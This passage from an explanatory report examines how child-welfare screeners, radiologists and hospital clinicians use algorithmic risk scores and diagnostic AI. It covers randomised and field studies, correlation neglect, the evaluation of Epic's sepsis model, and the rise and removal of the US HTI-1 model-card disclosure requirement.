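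If the benefit is real, it probably came from investigating different children, since the number of investigations did not change. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children whom teams screened in with the tool, compared with 6% without it. The investigators did not normally have the score, so a high score probably did not make them look harder. The children whom teams screened out with the tool also suffered somewhat less harm later than those screened out without it, although this difference was not quite statistically significant.

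Teams did not get these results by following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above average with it (p = 0.07 for the difference). These children all had the same score, so unless the difference is due to chance, teams must have used other facts to identify which of them they could safely screen out.

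The workers could look up almost all of the history the model used. But a team has several reports to get through in a morning, so even a redundant summary can help, as the fully informed chatbot did in the hiring experiment.

Grimon and Mills describe this with a simple model. A child's true risk is r, and the team perceives m = r + ε, where ε is the error from things like misreading a disorganised file. The team's best estimate is a weighted average of α, the average risk among all children, and m:

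estimate = (1 − γ)α + γm, where γ = V(r) / (V(r) + V(ε)).

V stands for variance, so a team with a less reliable impression should keep its estimate closer to the average. If true risk and error have equal variance, γ is 0.5, and a team that perceives a risk of 14 when the average is 10 should estimate 12. If the tool halves the variance of the error, γ rises to two-thirds and the estimate to about 12.7. Over many children, the average squared mistake in the estimates falls by a third. That the score reduces error is an assumption of the model, and the reduction could come from teams making fewer mistakes about the history or having more time to think about the call.

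### What the discussion notes suggest

Grimon and Mills used the teams' notes to check whether the tool changed what the teams discussed. They used a program that groups texts by meaning to find 131 topics in the notes from about 11,000 reports. They then tested whether the topics in a discussion could predict whether the team had the tool. Given one discussion with the tool and one without, the prediction would pick out the one with the tool about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. So the discussions changed only a little, and the topics were too hard to interpret to explain how.

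For that, the researchers counted words. They chose two lists to match ways in which the tool might redirect attention.

| | Examples | Notes with such words, without the tool | Increase with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family structure | "sibling", "brother", "custody" | 59% | 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.059) |
| Time | "new", "now", "immediate", "prior", "history" | 65% | 4.3 percentage points (p = 0.039) |

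Grimon and Mills interpret this as teams shifting their attention to facts that complement the score. Because the score already summarised the family's past, a team could spend more effort on what had changed and whether the new allegation mattered given that history. In one set of notes, for example, the team recorded scores of 8, 2 and 1 for the children, then noted that the family had used a crisis centre and that there were no marks or bruises. It screened the report out and arranged voluntary help.

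The word counts are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. The list of time words combines "new" and "now", which probably refer to the call, with "prior" and "history", which refer to the records the model summarises, so the increase could come entirely from teams talking more about the past. The tool also displays a separate score for each child, which could prompt a note-taker to mention siblings even if the team learned nothing more about them. Counting words about the present and the past separately would be more informative.

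The pattern of benefits fits the researchers' account better. Nearly all of the reduction in harm was among children with complicated reports, such as those with a question mark or a word like "unclear" in the notes, or those the team discussed for at least 15 minutes. A summary of the history should help most when there is a lot to work out. But these children also had more hospital visits without the tool, so there was more harm to prevent. The tool did not make discussions noticeably shorter, so if teams spent less time looking up history, they used that time for something else.

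### Whether knowing the inputs helped

Grimon and Mills say the workers knew the algorithm's inputs and were acutely aware of which information only they had. They suggest this contributed to the tool's success. Before the trial, workers had trained on examples of when to disagree with the score. In one example, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though state law required an investigation. In another, a child with a long history would get a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly described the tool as a summary of history.

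This probably helped. About 29% of the children had no earlier history with the agency. A low score for such a child partly reflects a lack of records rather than evidence that the child is safe, and a team that knows where the score comes from can tell the difference.

But the trial compared having a score with not having one. No teams got the score without knowing what went into it, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from that knowledge. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number would have helped by reminding teams to consider the family's history. There is some evidence against this. For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, teams tried to get a score but the system could not supply one, and these children did no better than the comparison group. However, that comparison is too small to settle the question.

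The Colorado workers' knowledge of the tool was also fairly general. The full set of several hundred possible inputs was public, but the county and the tool's designers had agreed not to disclose which of them the final model used, and workers got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. Their advantage was knowing a simple rule, that the score covers the past and leaves out the current allegation. Allegheny could have told its workers something similar without revealing how to change the score. Workers can use such a rule to decide what to consider alongside the score, even if they don't know how many points each input is worth.

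The evidence from the two counties does not show that how well workers use a score depends on how clearly they understand its inputs. Allegheny's workers knew little about the inputs and still made good decisions when the scores were wrong. The counties also differ in many other ways.

| | Allegheny County | The Colorado county |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A screener recommends and a supervisor decides | A team of about five, unanimously |
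| Information from the current call in the model | None at first, broad type of allegation since 2018 | None |
| What workers knew about the inputs | Mostly what they had worked out themselves | The general kinds of input |
| Effect of a high score | Screening out requires an override from 18 upwards | No obligation |
| Share screened in | About 45% | About 30% |
| Type of study | Interviews, observation and past decisions | Randomised trial |
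| What the researchers measured | Workers' beliefs, and how decisions compared with corrected scores | Children's later hospital visits |

Even the Allegheny studies describe different versions of the tool. The data on wrong scores end in December 2017, before the model included the type of allegation, and the interviews took place several years later. In Colorado, team discussion may have helped as much as the training, because one member could remind the others what the score left out. Grimon and Mills also mention a trial of a similar tool at another agency, but the trial had too little data to detect effects on what later happened to children.

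The tools differ in whether they use the current allegation, which affects how easily workers can tell what the score already includes. Allegheny added the type of allegation to its model in 2018 because workers wanted the score to reflect the call. This gave the model relevant information, but workers could no longer assume that the score was based only on past records. A screener who hears about a parent's drug use now has to judge how much of it the score has already counted. In Colorado, the agency kept the current allegation out of the model, partly because the text of new reports was not available and partly to emphasise that workers' own expertise still mattered. A model with fewer inputs may sometimes be more useful to a team because workers can more easily tell what to add, although neither county has compared the two designs.

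## Radiologists and diagnostic AI

Many diagnostic AI tools take a medical image as their only input. This is at least as easy to remember as the Colorado teams' rule about what their risk score left out. But a radiologist looks at the same image, so knowing the tool's input doesn't tell her how much of its evidence she already has.

### Three departments in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. The researchers watched the radiologists work and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had its own AI tool, and radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the tool's result. In published tests, the cancer tools had performed about as well as radiologists, and the bone-age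 tool had matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" over 95% of the time.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool displayed | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes around areas it classified as malignant | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| How often it differed from the radiologist's first opinion | In most cases | In a large majority of cases | In roughly two-thirds of cases |
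| What the radiologist could check | Neighbouring slices of the CT scan, different contrast settings, earlier scans | Enlarged views, earlier mammograms, health records, sometimes ultrasound | The same hand X-ray and a textbook of standard images |
| Whether the results regularly influenced the final diagnosis | Yes | No | No |

The lung radiologists examined the areas the tool had marked and worked out how its result related to their own. Lebovitz and colleagues call such habits "AI interrogation practices". In one case, the tool marked three spots that a radiologist had not flagged. He studied each one, rejected the first and added the other two to his findings. Another radiologist recognised two marked areas as normal bone that can look like a nodule. These radiologists valued the tool. When its results failed to load for one scan, a radiologist put the scan aside, then reluctantly finished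 her report without them.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. Each radiologist evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day, averaging less than three minutes per patient. They had plenty of other evidence to consult, so a lack of evidence does not explain why they ignored the tool.

The bone-age radiologists had time to check their estimates again, but only against the same X-ray and textbook. One thought a child's bones matched an age of 8 or 9, saw that the tool had estimated close to 10, reviewed the same images and kept her first answer. Many of these disagreements may have been harmless, since the tool gave ages to the month and the textbook had one standard image per year. Two estimates can differ by several months and still both lead to a diagnosis of "normal".

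The kind of help each tool offered may also have mattered. Lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and a circle showed them where to look. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to find it, and another outline on the image did little to help them decide.

Checking the AI's results took time, even in simple cases. Radiologists ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they have serious doubts, but the tools gave one on every case. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who buy AI to save time may press radiologists to work faster, which would discourage them from checking. The researchers lacked the long-term patient outcomes needed to show that the lung radiologists' extra work improved diagnoses. They also compared only three departments, which differed in their tools, images and workloads.

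### Hidden information and hidden reasoning

Lebovitz and colleagues focused mainly on hidden reasoning. They define opacity as the difficulty of understanding why a tool gave a particular result, and most of the complaints they recorded fit this definition. One breast radiologist could not see why the tool had marked some calcium deposits and not others that looked identical to her.

Some of the radiologists' questions were about information, though. Two bone-age radiologists discussed whether the tool used the wrist. If its software cropped the wrist out of the X-ray, only the radiologist had that information. If the tool received the wrist image but gave it little weight, the question was about its reasoning. A map of which parts of the X-ray most influenced the result could have helped with both questions. The tool's algorithm could produce such maps, but the hospital had not implemented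 them.

In the breast department, one radiologist dismissed the tool's marks because earlier images showed that a mass had been there for years. The display did not show whether the tool had analyzed those images. She had a good reason to overrule it if it had not, but if it had, it might have marked the mass despite its history, and she would have needed a better reason.

The lung radiologists did not need to resolve such questions before using their tool. A radiologist can check a circled area on a scan herself, so she can benefit from the circle without knowing what other information the tool had or how it reached its conclusion. This is much harder when the output is a single number, such as a bone age or a risk score.

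### A blood-clot detector in routine use

A more recent field study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists before and after eight hospital sites adopted an AI tool. For each scan, the tool either reports no clot or displays an orange alert. The alert also shows radiologists where to look, by including the image where the tool found the clot and highlighting the suspicious region.

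Radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year, and 12% by the second. When the tool found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time. These rates compare the tool's result with the radiologist's final report, while the frequent disagreements at the teaching hospital concerned first opinions, so the two are not comparable.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists learned that the tool was usually right or stopped checking it carefully. They did record how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the highlighted image. Radiologists who did so for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of the tool's positive results. The least engaged group, at 8% of alerts, and the most engaged, at 45%, both accepted 81%. The researchers suggest that the least engaged group bypassed the tool and the most engaged group examined it critically.

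The study did not measure what radiologists knew about the tool's inputs. A radiologist may know that a patient has just had surgery, which makes a clot more likely but may not be visible on the scan. If she diagnoses a clot that the tool did not find, she may have used such information or seen something in the image that the tool missed. To separate these explanations, researchers have to control the information radiologists receive.

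### Chest X-rays with and without patient history

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists diagnosed patients from a set of 324 past cases at Stanford's hospitals. The first results appeared in 2023.

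The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and had no patient histories. It gave a probability that the patient had each possible finding, and the radiologists then gave their own.

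In two of the three versions of the experiment, 68 radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI's predictions, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's estimates changed. They measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

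The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. However, their accuracy did not reliably improve, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, but some of that benefit may reflect how the researchers measured accuracy, since the specialists who set the standard had also read the history.

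The radiologists' judgements added useful information to the AI's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85. A statistical combination of its predictions and the judgements of radiologists who had read the patient's history scored 0.88. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions did not achieve this gain when they combined the information themselves.

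The average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate with the AI's predictions when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure. The predictions also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure and harm those who had been confident that a condition was absent. This second pattern is less convincing because some of it could be random variation between two readings. A radiologist who gives an unusually low probability the first time will tend to give a higher one the second time, with or without an AI.

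### Counting the same X-ray twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm partly to correlation neglect, the mistake made by the doctor who moves from 70% to 84% after two readings of one test. Here, the radiologist counts the evidence from the X-ray twice. The researchers use the broader term "signal dependence neglect" because two sources can overlap in more complicated ways than a simple correlation.

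Their model of how a radiologist combines the two sources is

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence ratio) + d × log(her own odds).

The AI's evidence ratio is how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if the patient does not. An ideal radiologist would calculate this ratio given what she has already seen in the X-ray, and would set b and d to 1. A radiologist with correlation neglect calculates the ratio as if she had not seen the X-ray.

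The version with correlation neglect fitted the radiologists' estimates best. Its fitted values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists also gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The researchers call this underweighting "automation neglect". *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in another experiment on AI advice.

People can be harmed by evidence even when they give it too little weight. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist reads an X-ray and estimates a 40% chance that this patient has it. The AI, which reads X-rays better than she does, estimates 30%. If she has noticed nothing that the AI missed, she should lower her estimate to 30%.

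But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so by itself the AI's prediction is evidence for the condition. It raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. If she treats this as independent evidence and gives it full weight, her odds rise from 2/3 to 2.57, or a 72% chance. With the weights from the experiment, her final odds are

(2/3)^0.88 × 3.86^0.26 ≈ 0.99,

which is a chance of about 50%. Underweighting the AI makes her error smaller, but she still moves in the wrong direction.

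Radiologists in the experiment made this kind of error. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average estimate, although ideal use of the evidence would have lowered it. The researchers calculate that ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

The radiologists made these errors even though the experimenters had told them that the algorithm used only the X-ray, shown them its predictions for 50 example patients and required them to pass a comprehension test. Disclosing the AI's input was not enough to prevent correlation neglect. Disclosure may still have reduced it, but the experiment had no comparison group that wasn't told the input.

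A radiologist also benefits much more from knowing which of the AI's evidence is new to her than from knowing that it analysed the same X-ray. She cannot tell from "30%" whether the AI detected the shadow she saw or a different one. Software could collect her estimate first and then use past cases to calculate what the two estimates imply together. A mark on the image, like the ones in the lung department, might also help her recognise evidence she had already counted. The experiment did not test either approach.

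The average also hides differences between radiologists, about 48% of whom improved with the AI. Experience did not reliably predict who would benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a reanalysis of data on radiologists, found that those with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. Metaknowledge about yourself may therefore matter as much as metaknowledge about the AI.

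### When to combine people and AI

If people use AI predictions this poorly, it may be better not to show them the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's predictions. They counted the cost of mistakes and of the radiologist's time, which they put at about $10 per patient. For cloudy areas in the lungs, if a missed case is costly enough, the best policy sends 51% of cases to a radiologist, mostly without showing her the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist assisted by AI.

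In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found something similar in a different task. People online judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes with a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left the other statements to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those statements added almost nothing.

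People gain from AI advice only if it is informative and they use it well. When an AI is 95% sure of a statement and its probabilities are accurate, following it gives the right answer 95% of the time. People who saw such confident predictions did worse than that because they relied too much on their own judgement. Predictions near 50% gave them little to use. If a human had to make every decision, though, showing the AI's probabilities clearly improved accuracy. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as exact probabilities.

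People relied too little on AI in both experiments, but for different reasons. In the radiology experiment, they gave too little weight to the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, they responded about correctly to the AI but were overconfident in their own information. If overconfidence is the main problem, telling people more about the AI's inputs may not help much, and feedback on their own past mistakes might help more.

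Better AI changes the best division of work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best policy would still assign some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This is consistent with the theory of Amin and colleagues, in which automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better.

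This estimate does not apply directly to hospitals. The X-ray algorithm dates from 2019, and newer systems may well read images more accurately. But even a system that read X-rays perfectly would lack the patient's history, such as a week-long cough, unless someone supplied it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a cough can help distinguish pneumonia from cancer when a cloudy area on an X-ray could be either. A hospital could ask radiologists to supply such facts, or it could give the AI the history directly, although privacy rules have made the necessary training data hard to assemble.

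### Whether tested accuracy is enough

People disagree about whether doctors need to understand diagnostic AI. In a hospital study by Lebovitz and colleagues, a leader of the hospital's AI research said that a tool needs no explanation if users can see that it performs well. Lebovitz and colleagues disagreed, because radiologists who knew of a tool's good published results still struggled to use it when its output contradicted their judgment.

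Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Critical Engagement* that transparency is valuable to doctors because it lets them compare the reasons for a model's recommendation with their own and decide whether to change their minds, a process they call critical engagement. They accept that researchers can test whether a model is accurate and fair without knowing how it works.

In one example, a doctor plans one treatment and an AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that she had overlooked a genetic risk associated with that ethnicity, and changes the plan. She could have made the same choice by deferring to an opaque model, but she would have learned nothing to use with her next patient.

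An opaque model also puts a radiologist in a difficult position when she disagrees with it. If the model is more accurate than doctors, keeping to her own plan is worse on average, but deferring means acting against her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues add that doctors who engage with an AI's reasons may keep their skills and become better at judging when to rely on it. They present this as one reason to favour transparency, though an opaque model's greater accuracy could outweigh it.

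One objection is that even an accurate explanation of an AI's recommendation may be useless. For example, an AI might recommend palliative care over chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton, and the doctor could not tell whether badminton was a sign of something medically relevant or a quirk of the data. Lim and colleagues reply that developers should design better explanations and hospitals should train doctors to use them.

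Another objection is that a second AI could give good medical reasons for a recommendation even if the first AI had not used them, much as a skilled speaker can defend any conclusion. Those reasons would then be weak evidence that the recommendation is right. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, displaying reasoning made people overrule the AI less often, which supports part of this worry.

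The chest X-ray experiment is a stronger argument for relying on tested accuracy than the one the hospital's AI leader gave. Most of the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had adopted the AI's predictions. They knew what the AI's input was, and some also had the patient's history. A doctor who thinks she has good reasons to disagree with the model may still be wrong more often than it is.

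A model's average accuracy may not apply to a particular patient. Suppose a model is right for 96% of patients who don't take a certain drug but only 40% of those who do, because it has no record of who takes the drug. If 2% of patients take it, the model is still right for about 95% of patients overall. A doctor who knows that her patient takes the drug and that the model doesn't have this information has a good reason to question its advice, even if she doesn't know how it reached its conclusion.

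If a doctor disagrees with an opaque model and learns that it never received the test result on which she based her treatment decision, she has a reason to keep to her plan, even if the model is accurate on average. Hospitals can test whether doctors handle such cases well. They could record when a doctor overrules a tool because of a fact it lacked, then check whether those decisions turn out better than other overrides.

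## Sepsis alerts and the US rule on showing a model's inputs

When hospital staff suspect a problem, they order tests and treatments, so a patient's record reflects their suspicion in a way that a chest X-ray does not. An AI system that reads the record can pick up those orders and produce a risk score that repeats what staff already suspect.

This problem has drawn most attention in sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis early. A sepsis model recalculates each patient's risk from the electronic record during the stay and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals use one made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic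 health records.

### How an alert can repeat a suspicion

Suppose a nurse notices that a patient is feverish and confused. The doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture to look for bacteria and starts antibiotics. Both orders go into the record. If the model uses them as inputs, the patient's score rises and triggers an alert for sepsis, which the doctor already suspects.

A model can also learn from orders indirectly. A lactate test helps doctors judge how badly an infection is affecting the body, but the presence of a result also shows that someone thought the test was worth doing. A developer might include lactate for the measured level and end up with a model that partly tracks which patients doctors are worried about.

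An extreme example shows how good such a model can look. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 80 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900, and order a blood culture for all 170. A model uses only blood culture orders and alerts staff whenever the record contains one. It catches 80% of the patients with sepsis, and 47% of its alerts (80 of 170) are correct.

Researchers often summarise accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This model's AUROC is 0.85, which most hospitals would consider good. But the model never alerts anyone to the 20 patients with sepsis whom the doctors missed. It gives the same score to all 830 patients without a culture order, so its AUROC among them is 0.5. In Amin and colleagues' terms,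 the model has zero value to a doctor who remembers her own orders.

It could also lead her to count her own suspicion twice. After ordering a culture, she should put this patient's chance of sepsis at 47%. An alert is eight times as likely with sepsis as without it (80% against 10%), so if she treated the alert as independent evidence, she would raise her estimate to 88%.

Real models use many inputs, so some of their alerts contain new information. Even a redundant alert can help a colleague who has just come on shift and does not know about the order.

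### Accuracy before and after staff act

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

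A more useful figure for a hospital deciding whether the alerts add anything is how many of the sepsis patients the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them. In 183 of those 843, staff had not given timely antibiotics, which is one in every 38 flagged stays. An alert would have helped these patients only if it led staff to treat them sooner, which the study could not show.

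Other hospitals had similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of this version, one of which covered nine hospital systems, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Results differed between hospitals by far more than chance would explain, so the average poorly predicts the result at any one of them.

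In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model was repeating clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, and varied which predictions they counted. According to the university's announcement, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also left out predictions made after staff had given antibiotics or fluids, taken a blood culture or measured lactate.

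The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs encoded clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, which would explain the drop. The drop could also have a simpler cause. A patient's blood pressure might fall, prompting the doctor to act and raising the model's risk score within the same hour. The model would then look much better after staff had acted than before, even if its inputs did not encode their suspicion. In either case, the doctor gains little from the alert because it rests on evidence she has already used.

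The test was also strict. Staff give fluids and measure lactate for many reasons besides sepsis, so the cut-off probably excluded some predictions made before anyone suspected sepsis. And patients with obvious signs get treatment quickly, which leaves only the hours when the signs are faint and sepsis is hard for any model to predict. But an early warning would be most useful in those hours.

### The second version

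These results are for the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in November 2022, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains how the two differ. The first was a regression model that gave each input a fixed weight. The second combines many decision trees, and each hospital trains it on data from its own patients. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines given and procedures.

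Several of these categories could make the score depend on whether staff already suspect sepsis. Readers cannot tell from the name "medicines given" whether that category includes the antibiotics a doctor starts because she suspects sepsis, or whether the developers removed those antibiotics and kept other drugs.

The newer version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the model produced many alerts, most of them false alarms, and its performance varied considerably between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

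An AUROC in this range does not show that the alerts arrive before clinicians suspect sepsis, since the hypothetical model that used only culture orders scored 0.85.

The result also depends on whether researchers evaluate patients or predictions. A patient scored every hour for five days has 120 scores. A patient-level evaluation typically compares the highest score with whether the patient had sepsis, while a prediction-level evaluation assesses each score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports both evaluations for the model's second version.

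| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |

The prediction-level figures are closer to a doctor's situation, since she sees one score at a time and cannot know whether it will be the highest of the stay. Of every 25 high scores, 24 would be false alarms. That may be a little too pessimistic, because a patient who stays at high risk for a day without developing sepsis produces many wrong predictions, and staff would not investigate each one. The patient-level figures can be too optimistic. If the highest score comes after the doctor has started antibiotics, it counts as a correct warning even though it came too late to matter, unless the researchers have excluded scores from after that point.

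The second version is trained using a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires an infection and signs of organ damage. Hospital records don't show infections directly, so researchers usually look for an order for cultures together with antibiotics. A model trained on such labels partly learns to predict when doctors will act. If nobody ever suspects a patient's infection, the patient may be labeled healthy, and an alert that correctly identified the infection would count as a false alarm. This makes the model's advantage over the staff hard to measure from records alone, and could make a useful model look worse than it is.

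### What HTI-1 required developers to show

For almost two years, US doctors have had a legal way to get some information about tools like this one. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals had certified software, so a certification requirement affects nearly all of them.

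ONC (2024) published the HTI-1 rule on January 9, 2024. It required certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for its predictive tools, meaning facts about where a tool came from, what it was for and how well it worked. Developers had until December 31, 2024 to comply. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition of a predictive tool, which covers tools that learn relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis alert meets this definition.

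Four of the attributes concerned inputs and training data:

- which patients the developer included in the training data or left out;
- whether the tool used certain kinds of personal data as inputs;
- how well the training data represented different groups of patients;
- how relevant the training data were to the places where hospitals would use the tool.

The second of these was much narrower than feature transparency, though the two sound alike. It covered race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and assessments of health status, such as disability. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) groups these as demographic data, social determinants of health and health status data. Developers could list other inputs, but the rule did not require them to disclose whether a model used antibiotics, fluids or culture orders. ONC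 designed this part of the rule largely to help hospitals find tools that might treat some groups unfairly.

Developers of certified software had to supply the attributes for the predictive tools they provided with it. If a hospital built its own model or bought one from another company, the certified software had to let the hospital record the attributes, but nobody had to fill them in. ONC proposed making the software flag any attributes missing for other companies' tools but then dropped the idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A doctor who found no information about a tool might therefore not learn whether its developer had refused to provide any or nobody had asked.

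According to HIMSS, developers had to describe the attributes in plain language but could display them directly, put them behind further menus or link to another page. So a doctor could receive a sepsis alert with a score and treat the patient without seeing the description.

National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that developers told ONC most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. The developers had an interest in saying so, because they bore the cost of the requirement, but the claim is easy to believe. In the surveillance game described earlier, people who had time set aside to read a six-page model card still found parts of it too complex to use, and a doctor with a sick patient has less time than they did.

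A low rate of opening the attributes during care could mean that doctors found the information useless, already knew it, or never learned it was there. Most of the attributes stay the same from one patient to the next, so a doctor who read them once during training would have no reason to open them again at the bedside.

### Why ONC removed the requirement

On December 22, 2025, ONC proposed removing the attributes as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The public had until February 27, 2026 to comment. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven more. One of those seven was the decision support criterion, from which ONC wanted to "fully remove" the "model card" requirements.

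ONC gave three main reasons in the final rule, as summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026): clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the earlier proposal had also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

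The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of about $108 million a year continuing indefinitely (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The estimate covers everything in the rule, so it is little help in working out what the model cards cost.

The proposal as a whole drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) worried that developers would start charging for information they had been required to provide, as an optional extra. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) warned more generally against replacing federal standards with each provider's own risk management. The California Attorney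 General's Office (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels and argued that the cards could show whether a tool was likely to be biased.

Some doctors agreed with the government. The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), supported the removal, saying that the required format burdened developers without giving users the information they needed to understand a tool or judge its effectiveness. It wanted a standard set of "clinically actionable" disclosures instead, starting with a tool's intended role and users. This objection is more interesting than the objection that the cards were rarely opened, because it implies that doctors might read a better card.

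Nonalgorithmic argues that bedside doctors were never the main readers of the attributes. A hospital's purchasing and safety committees could use them to compare tools before buying one, and later to check whether it performed as promised. If so, ONC measured the requirement's value for the wrong readers. But the argument would be stronger with evidence that the attributes had changed committees' decisions.

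ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, and published it two days later. It scaled back much of the proposal, removing 14 criteria instead of 34, but still removed all the source attributes and a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. The old requirement remains formally in force until the change takes effect on December 28, 2026. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether that would include new transparency requirements, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

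### Leaving disclosure to the market

Developers can keep publishing the attributes voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them in contracts. A large hospital system may have the lawyers and data scientists to do this well, but a small rural hospital probably has neither and would have to rely on whatever the developer chooses to tell it.

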